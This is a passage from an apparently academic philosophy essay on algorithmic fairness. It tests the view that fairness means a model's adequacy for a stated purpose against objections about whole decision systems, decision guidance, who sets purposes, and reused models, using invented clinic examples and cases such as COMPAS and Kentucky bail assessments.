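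If metrics are evidence of fairness, the impossibility results are less alarming, because two pieces of evidence can conflict without any contradiction in the idea of fairness. But this view also adds a reason to be careful about training a model to satisfy a metric, since the metric can improve without the model becoming fairer. Grote and Huang similarly worry about statistical notions such as equality of opportunity replacing richer ideas of justice, particularly when a measure becomes a target. The first invented example above illustrates the danger. Undoing the change that gave the model predictive parity would restore equalized odds, but only by wrongly flagging 120 more people in group B, and nobody in group A would benefit.

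Fleisher's account is the closest of these answers to the adequacy view. Both treat metrics as evidence, but Fleisher's account explains only what metrics do, so it needs a further view of what they are evidence *for*. An evaluator who accepts it could take fairness to be adequacy for a legitimate purpose in each group, or something else, such as Broome's proportional satisfaction of claims.

### Judging the whole system

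The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, also regards the metrics as diagnostics at best, but he has come to think that the field's main question is misplaced. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he distinguishes two things people might mean when they ask whether an algorithm can be fair. They might be asking about the statistical properties of one component in a decision system. Those properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so calling them fair or unfair is effectively a category error, a description of one kind of thing in terms that belong to another. Or they might be asking about the whole decision system, which nobody can answer by examining the algorithm.

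Computer scientists have an incentive to ignore the organization around a model, because doing so leaves them with a tidy technical problem. Narayanan calls this the framing trap, a term he takes from Selbst and colleagues (2019), who list it among several traps of abstraction. Another is the portability trap, which is to assume that a system moved to a new social setting will work there as it did before.

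Narayanan supports his argument with Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky. When the state introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although the scores were no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within a single county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

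Grote's view still evaluates models, but the reconstructed version is not open to the charge of a category error, because it doesn't treat fairness as a property that a model has by itself. A key can be judged only by whether it fits a particular lock, which means examining the lock too. Judging a model's adequacy likewise requires evidence about judges, nurses and clinics.

The Kentucky case is still awkward for the view because the verdict depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary, and Parker's framework allows either choice. The tool may have served Black and white defendants about equally well if the type of use is "bail decisions in this county", but it did not if the type is "bail decisions in Kentucky". Narayanan would start with the state's whole bail system and ask why the urban judges responded differently, which seems more useful than arguing about whether the tool was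 fair.

Narayanan's complaint that the field looks at too few harms is harder for the adequacy view to answer. He discusses software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. One tool gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Companies advertise that these products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows they have never allowed independent audits of whether the products work. The adequacy view does better than the metrics here, since a tool that can't identify good workers is inadequate for hiring even if it fails equally for everyone. But employers mostly use such tools for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Lower-paid workers therefore bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. An evaluator who examines one tool at a time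 will miss this unequal burden, whether they use a metric or judge adequacy.

Other objections concern what an institution owes to everyone, regardless of group. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, there would still be a serious question about whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. He cites a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people whose detention would be justified. In effect, they judged the tools inadequate for defendants of every race, a problem that an evaluator who only asked about fairness between groups could have missed.

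Starting from a purpose can also be difficult, because, as Narayanan suggests, people may have to work out the goals of an algorithmic system while they build and test it. He draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators usually compare specific policies, and discover how much they value safety or liberty from which one they choose, rather than agreeing on goals first and then looking for the best means. Narayanan's example is the allocation of donated organs, where saving the most lives competes with other ideas of who should come first. If he is right, a hospital can't always write down a model's purpose and then check the model against it, because its staff may need to see whom a draft model would put at the top of the waiting list before they know what they want the model to do.

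## Can the view guide a decision, and who sets the purpose?

Hospital staff who know what they want a model to do still have to choose one, and an auditor may later have to check their choice. With a fairness metric, the auditor can compute a number, but two careful people can disagree about what counts as "adequate". The work behind this objection and the next two concerns fairness metrics, the role of values in science and machine learning, and scientific data. None of it was aimed at *Fairness as adequacy*, so applying it to Grote's view is an extension.

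### Choosing between models

The philosopher Otto Sahlgren asks when a metric really guides anybody. In *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, Sahlgren (2023) treats a metric as a proxy for a principle of fairness. It guides people if they can use it to work out how to comply with the principle in their situation. Drawing on Richard North's work on principles of justice, he arrives at seven requirements. They can be applied to judgments of adequacy too:

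| Requirement | What it asks for | Adequacy for a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Tracks what makes a model fair or unfair | Only if the purpose covers what each group is owed |
| Consistency | Same verdict for identical models | Only when people use them in the same way and circumstances |
| Determinacy | Sorts models into permissible, impermissible and obligatory, and ranks them | Only if the purpose includes a standard of success, and even then no ranking |
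| Scope | Covers a well-defined, fairly broad class of models and uses | Well defined, but one type of use at a time |
| Coherence | Prescriptions fit the facts | Depends on whether the purpose is achievable |
| Constituency | People know whether the principle applies to them | Leaves open whether the hospital or the vendor must act |
| Affordances | People have the knowledge, skills and resources to apply it | Takes evidence about users and results as well as predictions |

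Metrics do not do well on this list either. Sahlgren thinks most of them fail the first requirement by default, because a formula does not identify which groups matter. They also need a threshold. If an auditor finds false positive rates of 12% in one group and 9% in another, somebody still has to decide whether the three-point gap is acceptable. Anyone who uses several metrics also needs a rule for when they conflict, such as always giving one of them priority.

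The adequacy view fails the consistency requirement if we read it literally, since the same model can be adequate in one hospital and not in another. A defender can reply that we should judge a model in a type of use, and that similar uses get similar verdicts. I think this reply works, but it has a drawback for regulators, who could not approve a model once for all its uses.

Determinacy is harder. Parker requires that users be "very likely" to achieve their purpose, and somebody has to turn that into a standard. Suppose a clinic has 100 places in a care programme. 200 of its patients would benefit from a place, 150 of them in group A and 50 in group B. The clinic can select patients with either of two models:

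| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Places that go to patients who would benefit | 80 | 72 |
| Group A patients who would benefit and get a place | 75 of 150 (50%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| Group B patients who would benefit and get a place | 5 of 50 (10%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

If the clinic's standard is that at least 75 places go to people who would benefit, only X is adequate. If the standard is that, in each group, at least 30% of the patients who would benefit get a place, only Y is adequate. If the clinic adopts both, neither model is adequate.

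An auditor can check any of these standards once the clinic has written it down. The auditor is then checking a number again, but one that describes what happened to patients and not just what the model predicted. So the adequacy view can guide a decision about as definitely as a metric can, but only through further metrics that people have to devise for each use, which takes much more work than running a fairness toolkit.

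A yes-or-no verdict also omits how far a model falls short of the standard. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, notes that people use a fairness metric both as a target and to measure how far a model is from it. Suppose the clinic's doctors, working without a model, give places to only 47 of the group A patients who would benefit and 3 of those in group B. Both groups would then do better under either model. The clinic would be making a mistake if it rejected X and Y as inadequate and carried on as before, so it needs to compare the models with its current practice as well as with its standard.

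### Whose purpose counts

The clinic's manager may prefer the first standard, while the patients in group B may prefer the second. The company selling the models may care most about a product that works in other clinics without changes. The dispute about fairness seems to have simply become a dispute about purposes.

Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, help to separate the factual part of such a dispute from the moral part. They discuss science in general and the "value-free ideal", which would keep moral and social aims out of the core of science. They argue that if scientists assessed hypotheses only for truth, only indicators of truth would be relevant. Anyone who wants other values to count must therefore accept that assessment has other goals too. Otherwise they endorse wishful thinking, treating a hypothesis as true because it helps people get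 what they want.

Adequacy-for-purpose offers a way to include those other goals. Lusk and Elliott give the example of a model that is adequate partly because it needs little computing power. This doesn't show that the model describes the world correctly, but it helps show that the model is adequate for someone with a small computer. Similarly, requiring that 30% of the patients who would benefit in each group get a place is a moral choice, but whether model Y meets that requirement is a factual question. People who dislike the requirement can still agree on the answer.

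This doesn't tell the clinic which standard to adopt. Lusk and Elliott discuss Kristen Intemann's position that value judgments in research are legitimate if they promote "democratically endorsed" aims. A vote among the 200 patients would be a poor way to apply that idea here, because group A has three quarters of the votes and does better under model X. Group B would need some protection against being outvoted, and the clinic would have to justify that protection with a view about fairness that it held before it chose a purpose.

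*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* addresses the more ambitious question of how to tell legitimate influences of moral and social values on machine learning from illegitimate ones. Some people answer by approving particular values, such as transparency. Others accept any value as long as the model performs well. The paper proposes judging these answers by "contextual adequacy", which means that a good answer must at least lead to models that are adequate in their context. It rejects the second answer because high scores on technical metrics don't guarantee adequacy in context.

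*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* favors Ben Green's "substantive algorithmic fairness" over the other approaches it considers. Green wants to reduce the social inequalities that affect a decision and the harm the decision does to people who are already disadvantaged. At the clinic, that might mean helping group B patients see a doctor earlier and offering other support to people who don't get a place.

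Grote says Green's approach has a clear purpose, which is to promote social justice in practice. I doubt it is clear enough. Grote himself objects to lists of approved values because people in plural societies rank values differently and can't be expected to agree. They also disagree about social justice, and the manager and the patients in group B could each claim to be promoting it. But Grote offers contextual adequacy only as a first test and leaves conflicts between acceptable values for later.

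Its practical questions are more useful. They include what the model is for, when people can say it has achieved its purpose, and whether there is a clear way to tell if it meets the constraints of the setting. If the clinic answers them in writing before it sees any results, it can't quietly pick whichever standard its favourite model passes. Some goals only become clear once people look at a draft model's choices, so the clinic should be able to revise its answers if it does so openly and gives reasons.

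The best reply to the objection about purposes is probably that the adequacy view requires a team to state whom the model is supposed to serve, which at least gives the people left out something to contest. Choosing between equalized odds and predictive parity also favours some people's concerns over others', but a team can make that choice without saying so.

### Models reused elsewhere

Wallis's objection to Bokulich and Parker concerns the separation between the people who generate data and the people who use it, and she proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model". She is not writing about fairness, but the same worry seems to apply to reused machine learning models. A developer may know nothing about the hospitals that will use a model, and the hospitals may know little about how the developer trained it.

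Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a new task, illustrates this worry. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* reports that fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy, but that inputs designed to fool the original model can also fool the new one. Models trained from scratch resist such attacks much better but are less accurate. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model could inherit its vulnerability to these attacks without knowing it.

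However, adequacy in Parker's sense concerns the results of using a model, and the hospital is in a good position to observe those even if the developer didn't foresee the hospital's purpose. A hospital can try a model on its own new patients, whereas someone who downloads a dataset usually can't repeat the measurements. So I think Wallis's challenge is weaker for models than for data.

If a screening model fails to flag a patient and nobody orders a further test, the missed cancer may only come to light years later, in another hospital. The hospital may also discover that a model works badly for one group but be unable to find out why, because the explanation lies in training data it has never seen. Model cards, which are standardized descriptions of a model, can help explain poor performance but do little to uncover missed cancers. An auditor who wants to compute false negative rates has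 the same trouble with missed cancers, so this is not a reason to prefer metrics to Grote's view.

The view is harder to apply to models without a single purpose. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* judges ChatGPT inadequate for customer service in diverse multinational companies because of cultural sensitivities and nuances of language. That verdict covers many different uses, but by the paper's own standard, someone would have to assess a bank answering complaints in Portuguese separately from an airline rebooking passengers in English. The model's developer can't do this for every customer, and many customers won't do it themselves.

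### What Grote has written since

Two later papers that Grote co-wrote are relevant to these objections. Neither cites *Fairness as adequacy*, so they probably shouldn't be read as his answer to its critics.

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz (2025) argue that choosing between an accurate model and an interpretable one (roughly, one whose workings people can understand) sometimes requires no moral judgment, if people specify the model's domain and purpose well. Many philosophers think this choice always requires one. Grote and Buchholz say that a trade-off exists only when nobody can satisfy both aims together and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect. A detailed purpose can remove either condition.

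Their example for the first condition is a model by Cynthia Rudin that predicts rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. It has three simple rules and is as accurate as COMPAS, so a court need not give up accuracy for interpretability. Their example for the second condition is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Researchers are far from understanding how proteins fold, and they want accurate predictions they can test in experiments. Prediction therefore takes priority for now, which makes the opaque model the better choice.

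This supports the adequacy view to some extent, since it shows that a well-specified purpose can settle what looks like a clash of values in the abstract. But somebody may just have made the moral judgment earlier, when choosing the purpose. That matters little for AlphaFold, whose purpose is to gain knowledge, but a lot in a court. Rudin's rules are transparent, but equalized odds and predictive parity still conflict if base rates differ between groups.

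Grote and Buchholz cite Beigang's modified metrics as a case where better statistics turned an ethical problem into an epistemic one. This seems too strong, because choosing what to match people on involves moral judgment. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, gives both moral and epistemic values a role in justifying algorithms that optimize for more than one fairness norm. Grote and Buchholz do allow that some trade-offs may have no epistemic solution. Their method is to spell out the two conflicting aims and the values behind them, map the settings in which people might use the model, and see which modelling choices ease the conflict in each setting. If no modelling choice does, people have to appeal to moral values.

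Grote and Buchholz call their strategies "model-centric" and contrast them with the sociotechnical approach of Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*. On that approach, an expert using a weaker but interpretable model might be more accurate than a stronger, opaque model. Grote and Buchholz are cautiously sceptical. In one experiment they describe, people could follow a simple model's predictions better but did not make better decisions, and they failed to correct the model's mistakes. In another, people who used interpretable models trusted them even when the output was obviously wrong.

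This emphasis is surprising because Grote had proposed a "sociotechnical view" of fairness, though the topic here is different and he and Buchholz don't reject such views in general. They also point out that the participants in these experiments were typically students or online workers, with no proper incentives and no experience of the model. The adequacy view depends on evidence about how people use models. If most of that evidence comes from experiments like these, a hospital can't learn much from it about how a radiologist will behave after a year with the software.

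Grote and Huang's demand that a revised concept be testable also affects whether the concept can guide a decision. They agree with Maya Krishnan that "interpretability" covers too many things to help anyone choose a model, and that people should name the specific property a task requires. The same complaint applies to "adequate", and the clinic's written standards are an example of Krishnan's remedy.

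Applying a standard to each group also requires enough data about each group. Grote and Huang discuss this in connection with intersectionality, the idea that belonging to several social categories at once can have effects of its own. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of categories. Five categories with two values each give 32 groups, so a hospital with 1,000 patients would have about 31 in each on average. If doctors chose the right treatment for 90% of the patients in one of these groups, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the model met a standard of 85%. Relaxing the standard for small groups would weaken protection for people who are often already marginalized. Grote and Huang describe a statistical test by Himmelreich and colleagues that checks for a minimum standard of treatment instead,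 but large disparities can remain between groups that meet the minimum.

Grote and Huang note that European anti-discrimination law is deliberately general, so that member states can adapt it to their circumstances, and that a precise statistical definition of discrimination can't ensure compliance because it leaves out context. This complicates the demand for precise tests and favours something like adequacy. Their example of a concept that works for both engineers and regulators is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result. It has a fixed mathematical form and two adjustable parameters, so officials can negotiate how much protection to require without changing the definition. The clinic could do something similar on a small scale by agreeing that every group must have some minimum share of places, and then debating whether that minimum should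 be 30%.
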